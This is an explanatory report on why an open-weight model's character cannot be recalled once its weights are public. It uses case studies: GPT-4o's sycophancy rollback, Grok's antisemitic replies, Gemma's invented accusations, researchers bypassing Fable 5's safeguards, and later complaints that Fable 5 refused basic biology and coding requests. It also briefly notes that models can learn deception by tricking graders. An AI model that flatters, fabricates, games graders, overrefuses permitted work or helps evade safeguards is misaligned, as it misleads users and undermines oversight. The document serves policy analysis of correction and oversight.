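# Why the character of an open-weight AI model cannot be recalled after release

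## Character, weights and how a hosted model is corrected

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Most open-weight models are language models that answer questions and hold conversations. A hosted model is one that people can reach only through servers run by its developer or the developer's partners, as ChatGPT users reach OpenAI's models. Both kinds of model have a character, which some writers call a persona. It consists of stable dispositions in conversation, such as the model's values, tone, candour and readiness to flatter.

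Developers sometimes discover only after release that they got a model's character wrong. If the company hosts the model, it can restore an earlier version, rewrite the model's instructions, retrain it or switch it off, and users get the change without having to do anything. If the weights are public, the company can still build a correction, but everyone who holds a copy decides whether to adopt it.

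### Where a character comes from

A language model produces its reply piece by piece, doing arithmetic on the text so far, and the weights are the numbers used in that arithmetic. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source software, describes them in *The Open Source AI Definition* as learned parameters that overlay the model's architecture to produce an output from an input. A large model has billions of weights, and none is a setting for candour that an engineer could edit, so developers change a model's character mainly through training.

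Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a large and varied collection. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, from trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Models also acquire some dispositions at this stage. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published at the model's launch, that a model may learn deception from deceptive text in the pretraining data, or later, when training rewards an answer that has tricked a fallible grader.

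The next stage is fine-tuning, in which further training on a smaller set of examples gives a text predictor a recognisable style of responding. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company carries out this stage, which it calls post-training. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and how much each one counts shapes the model's behaviour.

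The system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user, and it steers the model without changing its weights.

These influences affect one another. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces an odd verbal habit in OpenAI's models, which from GPT-5.1 onwards used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch. The optional "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The prompt explained part of this, and the rest came from fine-tuning, where a reward meant to teach the Nerdy style had scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. OpenAI had applied that reward only with the Nerdy prompt in place, yet mentions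 rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Answers containing the habit then appeared in the fine-tuning data of a later model. Nobody had intended the habit, but it was now in the weights, so deleting a prompt could not fully remove it.

### Open weights, open source and derivatives

A developer can publish a model's weights without the code and data used to produce them. To count as open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a release must also include the code and "data information" behind the weights, though not necessarily all the training data. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) objected that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. He accepted an exception for fields where the law bars people from sharing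 the data. By contrast, the Initiative says in its FAQ for *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that practitioners do not necessarily need the training data to modify a trained model. This dispute hardly matters for recall, because people need only the weights to run, copy and alter the model.

People who alter a model produce derivatives, models made from another model's weights or outputs. There are five kinds.

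- A fine-tune is a model after someone has trained it further on a smaller set of examples. The new training shifts the existing weights.
- An adapter is a small file of additional weights, trained while the original weights stay as they are. The most familiar type goes by the name LoRA. An adapter is useless alone; the user loads it on top of the base model, and the course page *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) therefore lists the exact base model and revision among the things its publisher must document.
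- A quantised copy is the same model with its weights stored at lower precision, which makes it smaller. Hugging Face, the company behind the main download site for open models, recommends such copies for users with limited computing power.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one. (Some guides also say "merged model" for a base model with its own adapter folded in, which is a different thing.)
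- A distilled model is one that someone has trained on another model's outputs. The maker needs only the answers, so a hosted model can serve as the teacher too.

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists adapter, merge, quantized and finetune as the four labels for a model's relation to its base, but does not list distillation.

### Rollback and the GPT-4o update

The developer of a hosted model can correct it in four ways, all of which require conversations to pass through servers that the developer controls or can cut off. Once the weights are published, conversations no longer have to pass through those servers. One of the four ways is rollback, in which the developer replaces the current version with an earlier one. This restores all the earlier weights and undoes everything the newer training changed.

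OpenAI has documented one case in unusual detail. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. According to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective. Instead, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

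OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited flattery. Its tests before launch did not catch the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for this kind of flattery, usually called sycophancy. It chose to launch based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

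OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Accounts differ on how the problem was noticed. OpenAI pointed to its own monitoring, which included user feedback. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints before the rollback, while Casper and colleagues credit "external evaluation". Neither of OpenAI's two posts mentions an outside evaluation, and complaints from ordinary users seem the more likely trigger.

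Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the problem. On Monday it started the rollback, which took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The episode lasted about five days from the first rollout, and OpenAI spent roughly three of them discovering the problem. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, by OpenAI's count, and none of them had to install anything or know about the fix.

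Rolling back an update also removes its improvements. Reverting the April update to GPT-4o meant temporarily losing its work on memory and its fresher data. A rollback also requires a good earlier version. This was easy to find for GPT-4o, because the fault came in with a single update, but it would have been much harder to find for the goblins, which became more common over several generations of models.

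Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality and other behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, to add sycophancy tests to its deployment checks, and to consider an opt-in trial phase. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, because it had not proactively announced this one.

### Changing the instructions or the filters

Changing the system prompt is the quickest way to correct a hosted model, but also the shallowest. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published leaked wording from before and after OpenAI's Sunday-night change. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe"; the new one told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison first took the old wording to be the cause of the trouble, then added a correction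 saying OpenAI had confirmed that it was not, and that the new prompt was a stopgap during the rollback. The flattery was in the weights, and the new prompt only discouraged it. OpenAI later wrote that system prompts are easy to modify but have a more limited effect on a model's outputs than changes in post-training.

When a model misbehaves because of its prompt, changing the prompt can be enough to fix it. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had added old instructions to Grok's prompt. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Staff then tested the prompt with different instructions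 removed and traced the problem to a few lines, including one telling Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. xAI removed those lines, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

Finding the cause took more work than editing the instructions. Early press coverage, including Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), had traced the behaviour to a different instruction, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and which xAI had removed on 8 July. The later explanation comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming stale code rather than a deliberate choice. On either account, a few sentences changed the chatbot's public character within hours, and the main repair was to delete sentences.

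Filters sit outside the model as well. The AI company Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that inspect requests and answers and block the ones they flag. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier trained to stop one technique for getting round the safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but also flags more harmless coding requests. A filter like this reaches every user of the service as soon as the developer turns it on, but it does not change the model's dispositions. It also needs a fairly definite target. Flattery would be harder to screen out, because it can colour a whole conversation without any one sentence being objectionable.

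### Retraining

To change the disposition itself, the developer has to train again. For GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, a little over three months after the rollback, OpenAI scored model responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early measurements on real traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI took these measurements itself, on models it had trained using a sycophancy score, so they may overstate the size of the improvement, though its direction is believable.

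Retraining is slow, partly because the developer first has to work out what good behaviour would be. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI was still developing ways to measure how its models handled users in mental or emotional distress. An update to improve how the model responded to these users reached ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, eight weeks after the launch, following work with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that 65–80% fewer responses fell short of what it wanted.

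A correction can also come too late for a model already in training. After OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, it removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training by then, and it came out with the same affinity. OpenAI fell back on an extra instruction in Codex, its coding tool. Codex keeps a copy of that instruction on the user's machine, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove it. Even with a hosted model, a prompt fix works only where the developer's prompt stays in place.

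### Withdrawal

The last resort is to stop serving the model. This ends access to the model, sometimes within hours, but leaves its weights unchanged. The clearest example did not involve character. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, citing national security. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities.

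Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and shut off both models that day. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running. Anthropic described the step as "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and objected that the finding did not justify a recall. The administration claimed that Anthropic had been unwilling to apply necessary patches, according to an opinion piece in The Free Press by a member of one of the company's advisory boards. Anthropic rejects that account. It complied with the order despite its objection, so anyone who can compel a developer can also use the developer's ability to shut off a hosted model.

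The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait somewhat longer. Fable 5 returned with the new classifier in front of it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more of their coding work. These users could not go back to the earlier version because they had no copy of it.

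## What a recall channel is and why publication ends it

Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 for everyone on the day the government's order arrived because no customer held a copy of the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, opens with that shutdown but is about models whose developers gave up this control when they published the weights.

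What Anthropic had, and those developers lack, is a recall channel: some means of changing or withdrawing every copy of a model in use without the consent of the people who hold the copies. A developer has one only if it can do four things:

- find the copies;
- reach them, so that a command or a new file gets there;
- replace them or stop them working;
- prevent anyone from putting the old version back into use.

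A hosted model is fairly easy to recall, as the GPT-4o rollback showed, because engineers can replace the files on the servers and block access to the old ones.

The recall channel lasts only as long as the weights stay private, so theft could end it as surely as publication. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote that they knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but warned that security at some companies may not withstand a sophisticated attacker.

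### Finding the copies

Nobody keeps a register of who holds a published model. A download site can count downloads, but one download may be copied to a thousand machines, and people can also share the file without such a site. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, gave an example in its 2024 report on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party controls its distribution.

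Altered copies are even harder to find. Researchers have developed two main ways to recognise them, but neither is ready for this use. A watermark is an identifying signal that the developer builds into a model or its outputs, while heritage inference compares models to work out whether one descends from another. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which current watermarks became undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (deleting some of the weights), all of which are routine for open models. Charting a site the size of Hugging Face with current heritage inference methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons. Those methods also mostly assume that a model has a single parent, so they work poorly on merged models. An investigator also needs some access to a model to test it, which rules out copies on a private laptop or a company's internal server.

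A company can identify its copy of an open-weight model more easily than the developer can find that copy. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file they received matches the one published. A company that kept records of these checks could tell at once whether it was running a version the developer had since found to be faulty, but the developer would still not know that the company had a copy.

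### Reaching and changing them

Even if the developer knows where a copy is, the model runs on the holder's computer without any connection to the developer. No new version arrives unless the holder has set up the surrounding software to look for one. This independence is one of the main reasons people want open weights. NTIA pointed out that organisations in healthcare and finance can use such a model without sharing their data with its developer. Giving the developer a way into every copy would remove much of that benefit.

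*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what the developer of a hosted model can do after release: monitor usage, limit how fast people use the model, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It argues that the developer loses all of these powers over downloaded copies. Toh and Jain want to restrict access to the most capable models, so they have a motive to stress this loss, but companies that publish weights describe it similarly. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. The framework says that a developer cannot centrally observe how people use, adapt or redistribute downloaded models.

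A filter shipped with the weights does not give the developer an off switch, because anyone who has the weights can run them without the filter. Casper and colleagues discuss two stronger ways to build one into the model. Hardware locking ties the model to particular secure chips. The other method uses homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data. The developer would publish the model in encrypted form, and only the developer could encrypt inputs for it. Every request would therefore have to pass through the developer, who could end all use of the model by refusing to encrypt any more inputs.

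Existing encryption frameworks can only handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while large language models have billions. Casper and colleagues also note that neither scheme is an open-weight release in the traditional sense, because users cannot run the full model independently. A developer can therefore keep a recall channel through either scheme only if it does not publish a model that people can run by themselves.

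### Keeping the old version out of use

Copies of a file are identical and cost almost nothing to make, so even if a developer somehow replaced 99% of the copies of a flawed model, the remaining 1% could supply everyone who wanted the old version. Download sites can remove the model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a determined person can still get it from someone who stored it or posted it elsewhere. Toh and Jain add that people can repeatedly download, modify and re-upload a derivative, and that each round makes it harder to trace the model's origin.

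If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, the users who disliked its new classifier in July 2026 could have kept running the model without it.

### A fix can exist without reaching anyone

After publication the developer can still retrain the model or recommend a better system prompt, but it cannot correct other people's copies. Tse and colleagues write that open-weight updates "only work if downstream developers voluntarily adopt them", and that nothing guarantees they will. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with closed models, whose hosts can roll out a fix to everyone.

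The people who talk to the model often don't make that choice. A company may build a companionship app or a tutoring service on an open-weight model without ever telling its customers which one. If the model turns out to flatter people in distress, the company decides whether to switch to the corrected version. Its customers have no copy to update and may never learn about the problem.

### What official reports and researchers say

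NTIA wrote in a 2024 report that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access to the weights" or moderate how people use the model. Elsewhere in the report, it said more mildly that once weights are widely available, it is "difficult to 'un-release' them". It concluded that policies restricting the availability of weights would work best on models not yet released.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more categorical. Bengio and colleagues write that "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled" and that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Their account is compatible with NTIA's, since both accept that removing a model from download sites makes it harder to get but does not remove every copy.

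These two reports mainly cover misuse, such as stripping a model's safeguards to get help with a crime. Casper and colleagues come closer to the subject of character by contrasting two releases from the same company. OpenAI could revert GPT-4o, but its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b "was not reversible". When they wrote, that model was being downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. They accept that withdrawing service can make a model much less accessible, but see "no reliable way to prevent existing copies" from being used and shared.

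The contrast is instructive, but it compares a correction that took place with one that nobody had attempted. Casper and colleagues do not describe OpenAI trying and failing to correct a character fault in gpt-oss-120b. Their conclusion rests on how downloaded files work, which is enough to support it. The download figure is weaker evidence of how many copies would need correcting, since the same user or automated system can download a model repeatedly and then delete it.

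Developers with a commercial interest in open weights agree that release cannot be undone. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls safe open-weight models "public goods" and still states that "release is irreversible". Tse and colleagues point out that a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls release "irreversible" because people can copy, modify, host and redistribute downloaded weights beyond the developer's sight or influence. Supporters and critics of open release agree that this happens but disagree about whether the benefits justify it.

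### Cars and software updates

The word "recall" comes from physical products such as cars. When a carmaker in the United States discovers a dangerous fault, it uses registration records to trace the owners, writes to them and pays for the repair. It can reach most of the affected cars this way, but it depends on the owners to bring them in, and some never do. An ordinary car recall therefore does not use a recall channel under the strict definition above, and OpenAI had more control over GPT-4o than a carmaker has over the cars it has sold.

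An open-weight developer has less control than either. It has no registration records to consult, and its model can be copied, unlike a car. Once a garage has replaced a faulty part, the owner cannot easily restore the fault and has no reason to want it. Even unrepaired cars eventually go to scrap, whereas a model file does not wear out, although people may lose interest in it when better models appear.

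A security update to open-source software is a closer match. The maintainers publish a corrected version and a warning, usually without knowing who runs the old one. In December 2021 a severe flaw became public in Log4j, a free logging component used in much business software. The maintainers quickly released a correction, but many companies had to work out which of their products contained Log4j before they could install it. The developer of a flawed open-weight model faces the same problem when other companies have built the model into their products.

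Many operating systems and browsers install security updates automatically because their users agreed in advance to let them, but open-weight models have no equally common arrangement. Programmers can also often repair a security hole by changing a few lines without affecting the rest of the program, whereas retraining a model may alter its answers on subjects unrelated to the fault. A business that depends on those answers has to test its product again before it switches to the new version.

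Companies may also have less motive to correct a model's character than to fix a security hole, which is a reason to expect people to adopt character corrections more slowly, even when both are free and easy to install. A company that ignores a security hole is likely to be among the victims, whereas a company whose chatbot flatters its customers may be making money from the flattery. The customers may like it too, as OpenAI's test users seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o before it launched.

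### Models that run mostly on a few servers

Many people who use open-weight models never download them, and instead use a copy running on a company's servers. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes weights and also runs its own chat service. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer a published model to customers, and names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among those that do. The largest models need more computing power than most people own. NTIA noted that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests can work.

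An open-weight model that most people reach through its developer's own service or a handful of commercial hosts still has no recall channel under the definition, because some copies are in private hands and the developer cannot change them. The developer can correct its own service overnight, as it could with a closed model. It can also find the commercial hosts, because they advertise, and ask them to switch to the corrected version. They may well agree, especially if the fault embarrasses them, but the decision is theirs, and a host whose customers have built products around the old version has a reason to keep offering it.

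The definition is therefore right about this model, but it leaves out the important possibility that most conversations with it might still get the fix. No developer can withdraw every copy of a model with public weights, but how much of the model's use would continue uncorrected is a separate question, and the answer can vary a great deal from one model to another.

### Residual use

Residual use is the share of a flawed model's use that continues after the developer offers a fix. To calculate it, divide the model's use into channels, such as the developer's service, commercial hosts and private copies. Then:

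R = Σ uᵢ(1 − aᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the share of all use that goes through channel i, and aᵢ is the fraction of that channel's use that adopts the fix. The shares add up to 1. The formula adds up the use in each channel that does not adopt the fix. The figures in this example are invented.

| Channel | Share of all use (u) | Fraction that adopts the fix (a) | Use left uncorrected, u(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|
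| Developer's own service | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Commercial hosts | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Private copies | 30% | 10% | 27% |
| Total | 100% | | 37% |

So the correction reaches 63% of use and misses the other 37%. A hosted model with a working recall channel effectively has one channel, with u and a both equal to 1, so R is zero.

In this example, persuading every commercial host to adopt the fix would lower R from 37% to 27%. Doubling adoption among private copies, from 10% to 20%, would lower it only to 34%. The developer should probably call the hosts first, since there are few of them and they account for half of the use. After that, nearly all the remaining use would be in private copies, where the developer has the least influence.

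A real developer could not fill in the table with much confidence. It can measure use of its own service and perhaps get figures from the hosts, but it cannot see how much use private copies get or how many of their holders have switched. Even if it knew that private copies accounted for 30% of use, R could be anywhere from 10%, if all of them adopted the fix, to 40%, if none did.

The fix can also change the shares. Suppose some users of the developer's service, accounting for 5% of all use, preferred the old character. If they switch to private copies of the old version, R rises from 37% to 42%.

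Finally, R counts all use equally. The model's flattery does little harm to a company that uses it to sort invoices, but it may do a lot to someone who confides in it every night. The 37% figure therefore overstates the problem if private copies mostly sort invoices and understates it if they mostly run companionship apps.

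## Withdrawing a published model: takedowns, licences and legal orders

A developer cannot change other people's copies of a model, but it can try to reduce their use by deleting the files from the sites where it published them or by enforcing the model's licence. A government can also order the developer to withdraw the model. These measures may affect what people and companies do with the model, but they do not change the weights those people and companies already hold.

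### WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024, a team of Microsoft researchers published two language models from its WizardLM-2 family on Hugging Face, a large one called 8x22B and a small one called 7B. The team deleted the files a few hours later. In an apology that Android Authority dates to 16 April, it said it had not released a model for months, did not know the current procedure and had missed a compulsory step, toxicity testing. It promised to run the test and re-release the models as soon as possible.

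By then several people had downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, the same sites Microsoft had removed it from, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. At least one commercial host of open models, OctoAI, also had a copy. OctoAI wrote that Microsoft had withdrawn the model almost as fast as OctoAI could launch it, but still invited readers to try it in the same post. OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so anyone searching hosts for the name WizardLM could have missed it.

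The people who re-uploaded the model were probably within their rights. The team had published both versions under Apache 2.0, a standard, irrevocable open-source licence that lets anyone copy and redistribute the material.

The takedown also affected older models, although the missed test concerned only the new ones. Hugging Face reported that the author had made all of the WizardLM models and datasets private, and warned that some demos would stop working. People had been downloading those models more than 100,000 times a month in total. A program that downloads its model each time it starts will fail once the files are gone, but a program with its own copy will keep working. Users of the older models who relied on the download site therefore lost access, while anyone who had saved WizardLM-2 could keep running it.

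Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because the company had skipped a test, and nobody had reported a fault in the model's character. The case is better evidence of how quickly a released model spreads. Few developers will notice a mistake sooner than this team did, but people still had time to copy the model in the few hours before it was withdrawn.

### Gemma

Google's Gemma models had been public for much longer when Google restricted access to one of them. Gemma is a family of open-weight models, some small enough to run on a phone. In autumn 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained that Gemma was inventing crimes and attributing them to her. *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), published by her office, gives her account. At a Senate hearing she had questioned a Google representative about fabricated news articles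 linking her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to child abuse allegations. She then found that Gemma, when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, supplied links to more articles that did not exist. A model that invents an accusation when it lacks information also has a fault of candour, which is part of its character.

On 31 October Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google said, as quoted by VentureBeat, that it had never meant Gemma for consumers and that non-developers had been asking it factual questions there. Developers could still use the model through Google's API, which lets other software send requests to it. The headline of the OECD's entry in a public log of AI incidents, *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025), overstates what happened, because Google had closed only one way of reaching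 the model.

According to Blackburn's summary of its reply, Google told her that all language models make such errors and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was a sufficient remedy. Blackburn (2025) rejected both points in a letter to Google's chief executive on 19 November. She wrote that developers had already exported the weights and built them into hundreds of applications, and that the removal did nothing to stop them from distributing variations of the same model. She also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. That figure probably counts downloads, in which case the number of people is much smaller, but her argument does not depend on it.

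She was right about the existing copies. She wanted Google to shut its models down until it could control them. Google could have done that with Gemini, which it hosts, but not with copies of Gemma on other people's machines. She also pointed out that Gemini did not invent charges when asked the same question. This is some evidence that Google could have built a better Gemma, though it comes from a single question.

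She was less fair about the removal itself. AI Studio is easier for beginners than Google's other developer tools, as VentureBeat notes, so its users probably included many of the people most likely to believe an invented news story. Google cut off their access to the model there in a day, without having to persuade anyone.

### What a takedown achieves

After a takedown, anyone who would have downloaded the model from its official page has to learn that it exists, find someone else's copy and decide whether to trust it. Many casual users will not bother, and companies that accept files only from the original publisher will have to go without unless they already have the model. Takedowns therefore mainly reduce the number of new users. They help more when they come early, before most of the people who want the model have it, so they are poorly suited to character flaws that take months to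 notice.

Takedowns also give people a reason to keep copies. After the Gemma episode, VentureBeat advised businesses to save their work before a model disappears, because anyone without a local copy can lose access whenever the owner decides. Businesses that follow this advice will still have their copies after the next takedown, whatever the reason for it.

### What developers have written into their licences

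A licence sets the conditions for using a model, so a developer could in principle use one to reserve a right of recall. Some early licences came close to this. In August 2022 BigScience, the research collaboration that built the language model BLOOM, issued a general "responsible AI licence" called Open RAIL-M (BigScience, 2022). CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), a version for the image generator Stable Diffusion, followed four days later. Both licences let anyone copy and modify the model but forbid a list of harmful uses. A revised version, the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), came out in November. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026, cover the Gemma models except Gemma 4, which has a separate licence.

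The table compares these documents with Apache 2.0 and MIT, two permissive licences that software developers have used for decades.

| Licence | Power to restrict use | Updates | Ending the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience and CompVis, August 2022 | Licensor may restrict use that breaks the licence, "remotely or otherwise" | Licensor may update the model electronically; users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version | Copyright licence is irrevocable |
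| *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, November 2022 | Same as above | No provision | Copyright licence is irrevocable |
| Google, April 2026 | Google may restrict use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms | Google may update Gemma; users have no duty to switch | Google may terminate for breach; the user must then delete every copy and derivative |
| Apache 2.0 | None | No provision | Copyright licence is irrevocable |
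| MIT | None | No provision | No termination clause |

The duty to run the latest version comes closest to a recall of any term in these licences, because it applies even to users who have done nothing wrong. If BigScience had found that a model flattered people and had released a corrected one, every licensee would have had to make "reasonable efforts" to adopt it. That standard is loose, and a business could argue that it doesn't require retesting a whole product because of a change in tone.

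The duty can also disappear when someone alters the model. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a guide by people involved in the project, a person who publishes a derivative must pass on the list of forbidden uses but may otherwise choose the terms. Someone could therefore fine-tune the flawed model and release the result under terms that don't mention updates.

Three months later, the revised CreativeML licence omitted the right to update the model and users' duty to keep up with updates. A similar licence from BigCode, a project that builds code-writing models, also reserves only the right to restrict use that violates the licence, according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB. Many of the people these licences were meant to attract wanted a model that stayed the same, so the update clause would have been awkward for them.

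The remaining powers all depend on a breach by the user, and a fault in the model does not count as one. Under the 2026 terms, Google could not make a developer who had complied with them delete Gemma because it had defamed a senator. The terms apply to every copy of Gemma, including one downloaded from a re-upload. They also count as a derivative any model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly, and a user who loses the licence must delete that model as well as Gemma.

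A developer might try to argue that continuing to use a model with a flawed character is itself a forbidden use. The BigScience and CreativeML licences prohibit exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group, such as people of a certain age or mental condition, in order to distort their behaviour harmfully. The owner of a companionship app who knew that its model encouraged delusions, and kept the model because the affected users paid, might fall under that clause. An owner who had not got round to updating the model probably would not, since the wording seems to require an intention to exploit.

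A permissive licence gives the developer no right to recall a model. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*, a guide for researchers, names MIT and Apache 2.0 as examples of the open software licences that many models use. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, still among the heavily downloaded open-weight models in 2026, under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek released R1 under MIT. Neither company reserved a right in those licences to restrict the model or require anyone to update it. This is part of the attraction for businesses, which can build on such a model without worrying that the developer will change its mind.

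### Enforcing a licence

The developer cannot disable downloaded weights from a distance, despite the word "remotely" in these clauses. To enforce the right against a private copy, the developer would have to find it and threaten to sue its owner.

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who specialises in software licences, doubted that this would happen often. He wrote that developers give up some control just by releasing their work, and that no licence can give them all of it back. Some people never read the terms or do not care about them. Lawyers are expensive, and the defendant may have nothing to offer except a promise to stop.

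Mitchell also found it unclear who could sue. In his example, BigScience publishes a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass him online. The licence obliges the company to include enforceable restrictions in its own terms, but Mitchell could not tell whether the company must also enforce them, or whether BigScience or the victim could take the harasser to court. He thought a stronger licence could require downstream developers to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations, and could give the people harmed a right to sue. For the existing licence, the RAIL Initiative's guide leaves enforcement to each licensor's discretion. It says the restrictions might not be enough, but that the possibility of enforcement is a deterrent.

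Mitchell agreed about deterrence, at least for those who could be found and held to account, which in practice means companies, above all commercial hosts. Google's terms explicitly cover offering Gemma as a hosted service. In the invented example of residual use, 37% of a model's use stayed uncorrected, with hosts accounting for 10 percentage points and private copies for 27. A licence with a firm duty to update could plausibly remove most of the 10. It might also remove some of the 27, because private copies include those inside large companies whose lawyers read licences, but it would do little about copies held by individuals.

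Contracts could impose such a duty, but no major licence now does so in a form that would still apply after fine-tuning. A developer that wanted one would have to include it before publishing the model, when it does not yet know of any flaw, and would risk losing users to a rival with an MIT licence.

### California's shutdown bill

Governments can compel people who never agreed to any terms. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers, before they began training a model, to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Developers would also have had to describe in writing the conditions under which they would use this ability. The bill would have applied initially to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, and to some expensive fine-tunes of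 them. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the text.

The bill defined a full shutdown as halting the training, the model and all its derivatives, but it included the model and derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so the shutdown duty covered a copy on the developer's own servers but not an identical copy on a stranger's computer.

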